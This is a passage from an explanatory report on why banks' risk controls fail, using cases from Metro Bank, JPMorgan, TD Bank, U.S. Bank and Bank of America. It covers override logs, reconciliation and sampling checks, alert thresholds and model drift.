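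Other exceptions weren't counted. In 2019 Credit Suisse cut the standard margin on Archegos's swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%, in effect a discount from its usual pricing of risk. The bank approved the cut on condition that the margin would rise if Archegos's holding in a stock became large relative to daily trading in it. The two sides agreed this by email but never put it in a formal contract, and nobody at the bank set up a process to check the condition. Archegos's holdings regularly passed the thresholds, but the bank never charged the higher margin.

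An analyst also overrode the bank's credit-rating model by changing an input. Archegos was borrowing about six times its capital, but in the review that led to the lower rating, the analyst entered four to five times, reasoning that some of its positions offset others. The true figure would have lowered the rating by one more notch. The adjustment may have been defensible, but it would not appear in any override log because the model itself produced the rating. To find such cases, reviewers have to compare what staff enter with the original data.

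Consumer lenders can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a branch manager cuts the interest rate for a customer who mentions a cheaper offer elsewhere, and writes nothing down. A year later, nobody can tell whether the other offer existed, or whether similar customers of another race or sex got the same treatment. Exceptions to the pricing model may be discriminatory even if the model's own prices are not, so a bank that tests only the model could miss the discrimination.

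### What 80 overrides can tell a lender

A simple log would record the model's estimate, the person who overrode it, the reason and the outcome. The personal-loan model from the first section declines anyone with an estimated 5% or higher chance of default within a year. Suppose it declines 1,000 applicants, and staff approve 80 of them by hand, for whom the model's average estimate is 10%. If the model's estimates are accurate and the staff know nothing extra, about eight of the 80 will default within a year.

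| Defaults among the 80 | Default rate | Chance of a result at least this far from eight, in the same direction, if the true rate is 10% | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | about 1% | The model is too harsh, or staff chose well |
| 5 | 6.3% | about 18% | Too early to say |
| 8 | 10% | not applicable | The model was about right, and staff added nothing overall |
| 16 | 20% | about 0.5% | Staff chose badly, or the model is too lenient |

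The chances assume that defaults are independent. In a recession many borrowers default together, and a bank should then be slower to draw conclusions.

Two defaults among the 80 would be good news for the lender, but the log alone can't show whether the staff chose well or the model was too strict. The staff picked these 80 people, and the bank has no outcomes for the other 920. One way to find out is to approve a random sample of 80 from the remaining applicants with similar scores. If 10% of them default, the model was right and the staff have useful knowledge. If only 2.5% default, the model is too strict and the bank is turning away good customers.

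At a loss of $6,000 per default, eight defaults in this test cost the bank $48,000, less the interest from those who repay. Some borrowers will also be worse off for having taken a loan they couldn't afford, so a careful bank might restrict the sample to people just over the cut-off.

The reasons for the overrides matter as much as the overall default rate. Suppose staff approved 50 of the 80 applicants because they had seen proof of income that the model lacked, and one of those applicants defaulted. Staff approved the other 30 because they were long-standing customers, and seven defaulted. The default rate was 2% in the first group and 23% in the second, but the overall rate of 10% would suggest that the staff added nothing. The bank should add proof of income to the model and stop approving people out of loyalty.

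The same log is much weaker evidence about individual loan officers. If 20 officers made four overrides each, one officer with two defaults may have been unlucky. A bank would need several years of records to judge its staff this way.

### When the override is right

Models learn from past cases, and people sometimes know that the present case is different. An engineer who has just moved from abroad may have no local credit history, so a model that relies on that history will give them a poor score. A loan officer who can read the engineer's foreign records has information the model lacks. Banks apply overlays to loss forecasts for the same reason.

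One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock once the price had moved 5% from where it stood when the order arrived. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, prices were swinging so much that the trading desk raised the threshold to 15%. This was reasonable because the original setting wasn't designed for such a market, but nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the mistaken trade more than two years later. The old setting would have suspended more of the orders, and the desk would have sold less. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold within days of the trade.

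So banning overrides would be a mistake, and a bank can concentrate its reviews on the overrides that matter most. In trading, overrides that loosen a limit deserve more attention than those that tighten one, because a needless refusal usually loses the bank only some business. In lending, overrides that reject applicants whom the model approved also deserve attention, even though they seem cautious, because the bank cannot tell from default rates whether those rejections were mistaken or unfair.

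## How can a monitoring system miss activity for years without anyone noticing?

Staff at Citigroup and Credit Suisse ignored warnings. A monitor that gives no warning is harder to judge, because there may be nothing wrong or the monitor may not be receiving the data. Between 2016 and 2020, Metro Bank, a British retail bank, failed to screen more than 60 million transactions for signs of money laundering. JPMorgan failed to screen billions of orders for market manipulation, some of them as early as 2014. Both banks had accidental coverage gaps, in which activity they meant to monitor never reached the system. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, deliberately left most of its payments out of its monitoring.

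A partial loss of data is harder to notice than a complete one. If a system normally raises 100 alerts a day and its data feed stops, the alerts stop too, and somebody will ask why. If the feed instead loses 6% of transactions, roughly the share that Metro missed, the system raises about 94 alerts a day, and random variation alone moves the daily count by about 10 in either direction. Over 250 working days the shortfall is 1,500 alerts out of 25,000, which is far too many to blame on chance, but the bank can notice this only if it knows how many alerts a normal year produces. Metro's fault had been there since launch, so the bank had never had a normal year. JPMorgan's largest gap also went back to about the time it adopted its surveillance system.

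### Metro Bank's missing accounts

Metro switched on its automated transaction monitoring on 6 June 2016. The monitor received customer, account and transaction records from a copy of the bank's main records. It accepted an account record only if it already held the customer's record, and a transaction record only if it already held the account's. Rejected records went into folders that staff called "Bad Data".

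According to the Financial Conduct Authority's notice of November 2024, the fault arose when a customer opened an account and used it on the same day. The account record then carried a timestamp one day after the processing day, but the extraction program looked for records stamped one day before the processing day, so it left the account out of the feed. The customer record and the transactions went through as usual, but the monitor didn't recognise the account number and rejected every transaction on it until the account record was updated.

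For example, a customer opens an account on Monday morning and pays in £4,000 that afternoon. The monitor receives records of the customer and the payment but not the account, so it rejects the payment record. On Tuesday the customer sends £3,900 abroad, and the monitor rejects that record too. Many honest customers pay into a new account straight away, but so do people who open one to move criminal money quickly, so the gap left a risky period unmonitored.

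Because of the error, the system did not monitor about 46.7 million transactions, worth £31.6 billion, on some 166,000 accounts. Another 13.8 million transactions went unmonitored over the same three years, and Metro could not work out how many were missed because of the timestamp rather than other data problems. The system also couldn't process old transactions, so correcting an account didn't make it check the payments it had already missed.

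### The staff who looked in the folder

Metro's IT staff expected trouble with rejected records before the system went live. The bank assigned one team to correct rejected customer records, but by 2018 the team could fix only about a third of them, because it had no access to the records of a division that served pension providers, accountants and other intermediaries. Nobody was assigned to handle rejected accounts or transactions.

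In the second half of 2017, staff took their concerns to a senior member of the committee that oversaw financial crime. On 18 January 2018 the committee agreed to have the problem reviewed and to hear the results in February. It then deleted this action from the final minutes on the grounds that the concern "had not yet been substantiated", even though the review was supposed to substantiate it. With no action on record, the committee didn't return to the subject for 15 months.

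More junior staff wrote a report anyway. By April 2018 they had worked out that the monitor was missing only 0.5% of customers but had rejected 1.6 million transactions in March, or 10.8% of the total. They also pointed out that nobody compared the bank's records with the monitor's, and that a record that failed to extract "may fail silently", as was happening with the missing accounts.

However, the report concentrated on faulty customer records, such as those with a missing postcode, which weren't the main cause. The staff could have suspected this from their own figures. For 0.5% of customers to account for 10.8% of transactions, they would have to transact more than 20 times as often as the average customer. A pension provider might do that, but it was worth checking. The monitor recorded why it rejected records, and the main reason for transactions was an unknown account number. Someone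 could have looked up the accounts for 20 rejected transactions and found that most were valid.

A second committee ranked the problem among its top five risks in May 2018. In August it stopped tracking the problem because the junior employee responsible for it was moving to another team. Outside consultants reported in March 2019 that the monitor was rejecting about 20% of transactions, and they too attributed this mainly to the intermediaries' records. They added that nobody appeared to have checked whether the feed was complete, and rated this a medium priority.

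On 17 April 2019, Metro's staff came across the timestamp error while testing an upgrade to the main records system. The bank put in a fix on 21 July, and rejected transactions fell from 1,352,665 in July to 438 in August.

Metro then ran its monitoring rules over the missed transactions separately, which took until March 2022 and produced 15,108 alerts. As a result, the bank sent the authorities 153 reports of suspicious activity and gave 43 customers notice that it was closing their accounts. It had already filed 1,403 reports on customers in the same group, so they had not been entirely unmonitored. The review itself initially missed some affected customers, because a coding error led it to count about 152,000 instead of 212,000. An internal audit caught the error, and about a third of the alerts came from the extra work that followed.

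### Totals that balance

An obvious safeguard is to count the records at both ends of the feed:

records sent = records loaded + records rejected

Metro introduced this check on 17 December 2020, four and a half years after launch. The source database began to send a daily count with its files, and staff received an email if the totals didn't match. The Financial Conduct Authority considers this the bank's first effective reconciliation, and believes that having one from 2016 could have exposed the timestamp error sooner. Whether it would have done so depends on which numbers the bank compared.

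| Type of record | In the bank's records | Sent | Loaded | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| New accounts | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Transactions | 500,000 | 500,000 | 450,000 | 50,000 |

On every row, the number sent equals the number loaded plus the number rejected, so no email goes out. The 400 missing accounts don't cause a mismatch because the bank never sent them, and the rejected transactions don't cause one because the formula adds them to the number loaded.

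If a bank opens 1,000 accounts but sends only 600 to the monitor, staff can discover the gap by comparing the monitor with the original records instead of with the feed. Metro first made this comparison in July 2019, after it had found the error, and learned that about 238,000 accounts were missing. The timestamp error had caused most of the omissions, and nearly all the other missing accounts had never had a transaction.

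The other clue is that the monitor rejected 10% of transactions. A bank that had decided beforehand to investigate any rejection rate above, say, 0.1% would have started on the first day. Without such a limit, people soon get used to seeing a daily total of rejected records. The equation is still worth checking because it catches a file that arrives half empty, but it was the wrong check for this fault.

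Metro's rejected share was also hard to interpret because it included internal transactions that didn't need monitoring, such as entries between the bank's own ledgers. The bank sent these transactions to the monitor but left the internal accounts out of the feed. The monitor rejected the transactions because it had no matching accounts, which added thousands of records a day to the folders. If 5,000 of the 50,000 rejections in the table were internal, the true share of customer transactions rejected would be 45,000 out of 495,000, or 9.1%. Metro's staff couldn't make this correction routinely until 14 December 2020, when the bank removed internal transactions from the feed.

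This does less to explain why Metro didn't understand its exposure than the regulator's emphasis on it suggests. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000 a day, internal transactions made up at most about 300,000 of the 1.6 million rejections that staff counted in March 2018, and at least 1.3 million had some other cause. Other estimates ran as high as 26% of the daily file. The disagreement must have made the problem look less certain, but every estimate was high enough to justify an investigation.

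The internal transactions probably did more harm after the fix. Once real rejections had fallen to about 14 a day, several thousand harmless ones could easily have hidden a new fault that affected a few hundred customers' payments. They also kept Metro from finding out until after December 2020 that its fix had worked almost perfectly.

### JPMorgan trusts the exchange

JPMorgan had a reconciliation process, but it exempted the data feeds where its largest surveillance gap arose. The bank's trade surveillance systems screen orders for manipulation such as spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, to give a false impression of supply or demand. According to the *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2024) from the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), more than 99% of the order messages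 on one US exchange from 2014 to 2021 never entered those systems. Most of these billions of messages came from three algorithmic trading firms that reached the exchange through JPMorgan.

The bank had set up certain data feeds incorrectly. Every quarter it checked whether some of its surveillance data was complete, but it left out data that came directly from an exchange because staff considered an exchange a "golden source" that didn't need testing. The fault was in the connection between the exchange and the surveillance system, so data could go missing however accurate the exchange's records were. An exchange's record of its own orders is about as reliable as such data gets. If anything, that makes it the best source to reconcile against, because any difference almost certainly comes from the bank's side.

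In September 2020 JPMorgan settled an earlier spoofing case with the CFTC and cited its surveillance of trading on more than 40 futures and options exchanges as evidence of improvement. In June 2021, staff who were connecting a new exchange found gaps in that surveillance. A worldwide review then found gaps of varying size on at least 30 trading venues. The bank told the CFTC that it hadn't known about them at the time of the settlement, and the CFTC did not contradict this. The number of connected exchanges is a poor measure of coverage because an exchange counts as connected whether the surveillance system receives 1% of its orders or all of them.

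A count of messages by exchange would have been more informative. Three large algorithmic firms send an enormous number of orders, so the exchange they used should have been one of the busiest in JPMorgan's surveillance data, but the data contained almost no messages from it.

Three regulators penalised JPMorgan in 2024. The OCC (2024) imposed $250 million, the Federal Reserve (2024) about $98 million, and the CFTC $200 million, half of which the bank could offset against the other two penalties. The OCC also required the bank to seek its non-objection before connecting to new venues. This makes someone prove that the data arrives before trading begins, but it seems an odd place for extra scrutiny because the bank found the problem by connecting a venue. The OCC ended its order on 30 March 2026 without explaining why, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading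 Surveillance Gaps* (2026).

### TD Bank leaves payments out

TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiracy to commit money laundering and to failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. In the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which is part of the plea agreement, the bank admitted that it had monitored only about 8% of its transaction volume. Its automated system excluded most cheques and all domestic payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries most American wages and regular bills. About $18.3 trillion in activity went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. The IRS's announcement, *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), describes the omission as intentional.

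The missing 92% is probably a share of the number of transactions, not of their value. The evidence comes from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces money-laundering rules. Its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) includes an internal TD estimate that a replacement system would cover an extra $220 billion of transactions a month, an increase of 123%. That implies the old system covered about $180 billion a month, or some 45% of the new system's total. The 92% figure and TD's estimate may use different definitions of coverage, and missing more than half of the value would also be a very serious failure.

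FinCEN traces the decision back to at least 2012, when employees proposed a rule for monitoring domestic ACH payments and a senior manager turned them down. An internal assessment in 2017 stated that there was "no active ACH monitoring" of domestic payments. Later assessments reported that the system covered ACH, although it covered only the small international part. Nobody had traced which types of payment went into the system. By then, someone reading the bank's paperwork would have concluded that domestic ACH payments were monitored, although some managers knew the bank had chosen not to monitor them.

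When a regulator identified the gap, TD replied that it had always rated ACH payments as low risk. It later could not find a record of any analysis behind that rating, and in 2017 it had put ACH in a group of products it considered high risk. Apart from the facts in its plea, TD neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's account, but much of that account rests on the bank's own documents.

Other gaps began as temporary measures. In 2011 TD managers paused a rule that flagged large cash deposits by businesses, and it stayed off for at least ten years. FinCEN calculated that the pause prevented more than 150 alerts about one group of customers who claimed to deal in precious metals. Unlike Archegos's temporary limit at Credit Suisse, TD's pause apparently had no expiry date.

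TD learned how large the gaps were in 2023, when it compared its old monitoring system with the planned replacement. "WOW, there is a significant difference," one senior manager wrote in August. Executives saw at least four presentations on the difference over the next six months. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the extra work. It did not tell its regulators or put temporary controls in place, and it began to act only after one of the regulators found out.

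TD had an accidental gap as well. In July 2023 its staff discovered that the system was treating some international wire transfers as domestic. In the previous month, 7.3% of outgoing international wires had "US" in the field for the destination country. The bank believed the error had been there since the system's first day, perhaps ten years earlier. These wires reached the monitor, so any count of the wires it received would have included them, but the rules for high-risk countries missed them.

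### Which checks find which gaps?

The four main faults respond to different checks.

| Check | Metro's new accounts | JPMorgan's orders | TD's excluded payments | TD's mislabelled wires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records sent = loaded + rejected | No | Yes, using the exchange's own count | No | No |
| Share of records rejected | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Monitor's totals against the bank's other records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
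| Random transactions traced from the original record to the monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if staff compare the contents |

Tracing is the most versatile of these checks, and it takes little work. If 6% of a bank's transactions are missing from the monitor, a random sample of 50 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). A random sample of about 40 international wires would have given TD the same chance of finding a wrong country code. On JPMorgan's worst exchange, tracing a single order message would almost certainly have revealed the gap.

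The sample has to come from the original records. If staff draw it from the monitor, it will contain only transactions the monitor received, and the test will pass no matter how many others are missing. Artificial test transactions can also miss a fault. A tester at Metro who used an old test account would have found nothing wrong, because the fault affected only accounts that customers used on the day they opened them. A small sample will usually miss a rare fault too. If one transaction in 10,000 is missing, a sample of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of including a missing one, so the bank still needs full counts.

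None of the three banks found its problem, or learned its full size, through a routine check of this kind. Metro was testing an upgrade, JPMorgan was connecting an exchange and TD was replacing its system. Three published cases can't establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that people who install something new have to ask whether the data arrives, while people who run an existing system tend to assume it does. A bank could pick one old feed each quarter and test it as though it were new.

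Gaps that a bank chose to leave need a different remedy, because somebody already knows about them. Some are sensible. Metro, for example, had no reason to screen entries between its own ledgers and should have excluded them from the start. A bank needs a complete list of its payment types, with a name, a reason and a review date beside each one it doesn't monitor, and it should check that list against actual payments. TD's yearly assessments resembled such a list, but they were wrong for years because nobody checked them against actual payments. A company that monitors AI agents would need a similar list of every place its agents run.

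A bank can also test whether an exclusion is safe by screening a random sample of the excluded payments. This test is better at showing that an exclusion is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. If staff examine 3,000 excluded payments and find nothing suspicious, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. For a bank that excludes 100 million payments a year, that still allows for nearly 100,000 suspicious ones.

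Whoever reviews the exclusions should not also be responsible for keeping monitoring costs down. At TD, the two executives in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme had each listed keeping its cost flat among their accomplishments for the year. Closing the gap would have meant asking for a much larger budget.

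## What happens when there are more alerts than staff to read them?

TD Bank kept its monitoring costs flat by leaving payments out of its monitor. U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, monitored its customers' transactions but limited the number of alerts so that about 30 investigators could keep up. Its own tests showed that the limits hid a lot of suspicious activity, and in April 2012 it stopped the tests. Bank of America, also short of staff in 2020, made the opposite mistake by letting an automated filter reject customers' fraud claims and freeze their accounts. Many of those customers couldn't reach anyone who could fix the problem.

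### What a threshold leaves out

Suppose a bank has a rule that flags any customer who sends at least a threshold amount, $50,000, abroad in a month. In one month the rule raises 1,000 alerts. Investigators find an innocent explanation for 800 of them, such as a house purchase, and these are false positives. They can't explain the other 200, so the bank sends the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR) on each.

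The rule's precision is the share of its alerts that turn out to be reportable, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Its recall is the share of all reportable cases it catches. The bank can work out precision from its own files, but recall depends on cases nobody has opened.

Below-threshold testing estimates how many reportable cases the bank is missing. Suppose another 4,000 customers sent between $40,000 and $50,000. Investigators pick 100 of them at random, examine them as if they were alerts, and find that 30 are reportable. If the whole group is like the sample, the bank is missing about 1,200 cases, and recall among these 5,000 customers is 200 / (200 + 1,200), or 14%.

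With 30 reportable cases in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 22% to 40%.

| Reportable share of the 4,000 | Missed cases | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 880 | 19% |
| 30% | 1,200 | 14% |
| 40% | 1,600 | 11% |

Even at the favourable end of the range, the rule misses about four in five reportable cases. A sample of 400 would roughly halve the uncertainty, but the current estimate is enough to show that the bank has a problem.

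Oddly, cases below the threshold are reportable more often than cases above it. Perhaps most of the very large transfers are house purchases, or launderers have guessed the threshold and stay under it. Either way, the test is useful even to a bank that can't hire anyone. A bank with staff for only 1,000 cases would file about 300 reports instead of 200 if it read a random 1,000 from below the threshold.

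The 14% probably makes the bank as a whole look better than it should. It leaves out customers who sent less than $40,000, laundering that the rule isn't designed to find, and payments that never reach the monitor. It also relies on investigators' judgement of what is reportable, because the bank seldom learns whether a customer committed a crime.

### U.S. Bank fits the alerts to the staff

The fullest account of U.S. Bank's monitoring is a statement of facts that its parent company and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed on in 2018. The company accepted the facts as true, which many banks do not do when they sign consent orders.

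In 2004 the bank began using a commercial monitoring system called SearchSpace. One part of it scored transactions every month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set it to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of one for every score above a threshold. The number started at 1,500 and had fallen to 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown.

Under a quota like this, the 500 highest scores become alerts whatever those scores are, so there are still 500 alerts if suspicious activity doubles. The quota could also hide a data gap like Metro Bank's, because the system would still produce 500 alerts from the transactions that reached it.

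The other part of the system consisted of 22 rules, and the bank capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes a further restriction, which stopped these rules from producing another alert on an account for 90 days after the first, even if the first had led to a SAR. Some restriction makes sense because one unusual pattern can set off the same alert repeatedly, but this one also blocked alerts about new and different activity on accounts that the bank already had reason to suspect. A limited review of three rules in 2013 found that the restriction had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

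Staff chose which alerts to read for several rules on wire transfers. In June 2013 the wire report listed more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

In documents from as early as 2005, the bank described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a risk. For much of the period it had 25 to 30 investigators. By 2018, after the authorities had intervened, it had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

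In 2010 the OCC told the bank to get an independent validator, who might have questioned the caps. Instead, the employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the validations and had a colleague read and sign them. The manager told the colleague that outside auditors would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and added, "Until we are forced to go there . . . you are sufficient."

### The bank stops the tests

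U.S. Bank had been testing transactions below its alert thresholds since at least 2007. In December 2009 the head of its anti-money-laundering programme wrote to the chief compliance officer that staff had tested 47 cases just outside the alert limits and filed suspicious activity reports on 17 of them. The memo gives the rate as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%. If the cases were a random sample, the true rate was probably between 24% and 50%. The programme head described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting. Nobody answered. A second memo followed in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

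The results had worsened by November 2011. Over the previous year, the SAR rates on the four rules that staff tested had averaged between 30% and 80%, with an overall average of 50% according to FinCEN. Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but had nobody to read the extra alerts. The bank ended the tests in April 2012.

According to the minutes, most customers who looked suspicious in the tests would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed at that point. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and a bank can check it by following the customers. An employee had done this for a small sample and found that fewer than half had crossed the threshold. The argument also left out what the others might do with their accounts while the bank waited.

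Ending the tests can't have saved much work if staff were still testing only a few dozen cases a year, but it did cut off the evidence they provided. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the real reason, partly because the OCC could ask to see them.

The test results later became some of the strongest evidence against the bank. A bank that had never tested below its thresholds could have missed just as much and been harder to prosecute, which gives cautious managers a reason not to test. Supervisors can weaken that incentive by expecting every bank to run these tests and by going easier on those that act on bad results.

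In 2012 U.S. Bank appointed a new head of anti-money-laundering, who ordered an end to the monthly alert quota. In February 2013 staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds, but they chose thresholds that would produce about 500 alerts a month, and the monthly total stayed between 380 and 610. Anyone who checked only the settings would have seen thresholds instead of a quota and thought the problem was solved.

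The OCC had received documents in 2008 and 2010 that showed the monthly targets and some test results. One of its examiners had repeatedly warned the bank not to base its monitoring on the size of its staff, but bank officials didn't disclose that they were doing so. In February 2014 a new examiner, who had once worked at the bank, found evidence of the limits and began asking questions. Getting clear answers still took months and the help of a new chief risk officer.

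The bank later re-examined six-month samples of its past transactions. The review produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 SARs, covering $719 million of transactions. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the SARs to the suppressed alerts and the rest to failures in monitoring high-risk customers and money transfers by non-customers.

U.S. Bancorp (2018) put the total cost of the settlements at $613 million. Employing 200 more investigators at $150,000 a year each would have cost $150 million over five years. In March 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* (2020), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes this as the first such fine for failing to prevent weaknesses in a bank's programme. Personal fines penalise the people who decide on staffing, but they may also make managers more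 reluctant to commission tests whose results they would have to act on.

### Warnings that nobody trusted

The problem at National Australia Bank was disbelief. In January 2004 the bank reported a loss of A$180 million on currency options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell a currency at a set price. The loss turned out to be A$360 million (Rajwade 2004, *Internal control of derivatives*).

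The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, reported on the case that March. It found that controls had failed "at every level" and that line managers had not heeded warnings from the bank's market-risk system, according to the trade article *NAB releases Apra report*. The bank also asked the accountants PwC to investigate. They blamed weak risk controls and inadequate supervision by managers, according to another trade article, *NAB publishes report on options losses*. An insider quoted by Ansley in The New Zealand Herald said that the desk had been over its limits for months, that the bank knew, and that risk managers signed off on this every day. The insider may have wanted to spread the blame, but APRA's finding about unheeded warnings is consistent with this account.

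PwC found that managers had known for three years that the bank's value-at-risk (VaR) calculations were unreliable, according to Crikey's *Confusing message from Standard & Poors*. The bank therefore suspended daily VaR reporting for currency options for almost two years without telling the board. But it did not formally validate or backtest the model, so it had little basis for judging whether the figures were too high or too low.

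People who distrust a warning system tend to assume it exaggerates, because they see its false alarms every day but learn about its misses only after a loss. National Australia Bank's currency-options desk greatly increased its exposure to the US dollar in late 2003, and junior staff eventually alerted management, according to The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes*.

An outside warning had not helped either. VOA's *National Australia Bank Comes Under Heavy Criticism* reports that APRA's chairman said the authority had raised its concerns with the bank's chairman in January 2003, a year before the losses became public.

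### Bank of America freezes accounts

During the pandemic, Bank of America ran the prepaid debit cards that 12 US states used to pay unemployment benefits. When a cardholder reported a payment they hadn't made, the bank might compare where the payment was made with where the cardholder lived, look at cash-machine footage or contact the cardholder. These claims surged in the summer of 2020. The *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, describes how the bank responded. The bank neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

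From 28 September 2020, an automated filter checked each claim against three indicators. If a claim met any of them, the bank denied it without further investigation and was supposed to freeze the account. Freezing an account also cut the customer off from their benefits. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

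By June 2021, the bank had wrongly denied about 188,000 claims based on the filter alone, according to the CFPB. The bank also reversed more than 11,000 refunds to Californians whose claims it had already investigated and paid. The order doesn't give the number of fraudulent claims that the filter stopped, so outsiders can't calculate the filter's precision.

Mistakes were extremely hard to correct. Californians generally had to verify their identity again through the state's employment agency. In July 2020 the agency had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 calls each. In August it answered and resolved 1% of its calls. The bank was in constant contact with the agency that summer but didn't mention the planned filter. Until March 2021 the bank made exceptions only for people whose complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group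 or the press.

Complaints are one of the main ways a bank learns about false positives. If hardly anyone can get through by phone, the bank reverses few decisions and the filter looks accurate. The number of reversals then depends on how many calls the bank can take, much as the number of alerts at U.S. Bank depended on how many staff it had.

A random check would have avoided this. Suppose the bank had frozen 100,000 accounts and investigated 100 of them, chosen at random, in the old way. If 20 proved genuine, it could estimate that it had locked out between 13,000 and 29,000 honest customers, after investigating only one account in every thousand.

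The bank also had an accidental opportunity to test the filter. Between 4 October and 2 December 2020, the accounts that the filter flagged did not freeze as intended. The bank could have studied what their owners did in those two months to check whether the flags were correct. Instead, on about 17 December, it froze the accounts, except where a customer had asked for reconsideration or the bank had already changed its decision.

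The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, the OCC fined it a further $125 million (OCC, 2022), and both ordered compensation. The CFPB also barred the bank from freezing these accounts on the result of a filter alone. That ban is rather broad, because it also rules out short automatic holds, which give staff time to look before a thief empties an account. The worst harm came from freezes that lasted weeks or months. The bank could have started with the block it switched to in March 2021, which customers could lift by verifying their identity with the bank itself.

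### When is it right to raise a threshold?

Banks complain, fairly, that most alerts are false. Only about 9% of the extra alerts in U.S. Bank's review of past transactions led to a SAR, and at Metro Bank the figure was about 1%. Lowering a threshold means more hours spent on innocent customers, and it may also make investigators careless, as frequent pop-up warnings probably did at Citigroup.

The 9% is also far below the 30% to 80% in U.S. Bank's earlier tests. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the later review covered more kinds of activity and one SAR can cover several alerts. The tests also used cases just below the threshold, which are usually more suspicious than those further down, so applying their results to everything below the threshold would probably have greatly overstated what the bank was missing. It is safer to sample in bands, for example $40,000 to $50,000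 and then $30,000 to $40,000, and estimate each separately.

The same method can justify raising a threshold. Suppose 400 alerts on one rule fall between $50,000 and $60,000 and yield four SARs, while 400 unread alerts on another rule would yield 120. Moving the investigators to the second rule would produce 116 more SARs at no extra cost. The bank should still sample the $50,000 to $60,000 band, because customers may change their behaviour. It may also keep a low-yield rule if the few cases it finds are very serious.

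U.S. Bank gave a similar reason for cutting its monthly quota. It wanted investigators to concentrate on the 22 rules, which were better at finding suspicious activity. That was sensible, but the bank also capped alerts from the busiest of those rules, and it kept the caps after its tests had shown that the caps were causing it to miss suspicious activity.

Regulators think a bank should set its thresholds according to risk and hire enough staff to handle the alerts. In practice cost always has some influence, since no bank can investigate everything. A bank that is short of staff can at least let alerts accumulate, so that its directors see a backlog of, say, 4,000 unread alerts and have to pay for more investigators or accept the risk. If the bank caps the alerts instead, there is no backlog to report. In 2013 two of U.S. Bank's new compliance managers tried to tell the chief executive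 about the caps, but the executive who oversaw the programme deleted that information from the presentation.

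## Did the models drift, or were they wrong from the start?

U.S. Bank's managers chose to cap their alerts. A model can also fail unintentionally, either because conditions change after launch (drift) or because the software already contains a mistake when it is first used (a launch defect). Much of the routine monitoring in the 2011 US guidance is meant to detect drift. But at Wells Fargo in the United States and Commonwealth Bank in Australia, the error was in the calculation itself and lasted more than four years.

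The personal-loan model from the first section could fail in any of these ways:

- **The inputs change.** The bank starts lending online, and the new applicants have shorter credit histories than the branch customers in the original data. The model may still be right about them.
- **The link between inputs and outcomes changes.** Rents rise sharply, so a person with the same income, debts and payment history is now more likely to default.
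- **The software is wrong at launch.** It counts only an applicant's largest debt, so everyone with several loans looks safer than they are.

Statisticians call a change in the inputs "data drift" and a change in the link "concept drift".

### Why a stable population can hide a failing model

The usual check for changed inputs is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts its customers into bands by score. It then compares each band's share today (actual) with its share in the data used to build the model (expected):

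PSI = sum over all bands of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero when the shares match and rises as they diverge. Banks customarily treat a value below 0.1 as stable and a value above 0.25 as a major change.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults in 5,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
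| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 | 0.5% | 10 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 | 2% | 30 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 | 4% | 60 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.063 | 2% | 100 |

The index is about 0.06, below the warning level. The bank's customers have become riskier, but the model's predictions already reflect that. It predicts 100 defaults, compared with about 83 for the old mix of customers.

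A year later the bank counts 130 defaults. If the model is right and defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 9.9, so 130 is about three standard deviations above the expected 100. Under those assumptions, a count that high would occur about once in 500 tries. Unless it was a bad year, something the model doesn't account for has probably changed.

The PSI could not have revealed this because it uses only the scores, which the bank has on the day it makes the loan. If every band's true default rate rises by 30%, the shares stay the same and so does the index. The index can also raise a false alarm. If the shares moved to 20/30/50%, the index would be 0.55, more than twice the level for a major change, even if the model predicted every band's defaults correctly.

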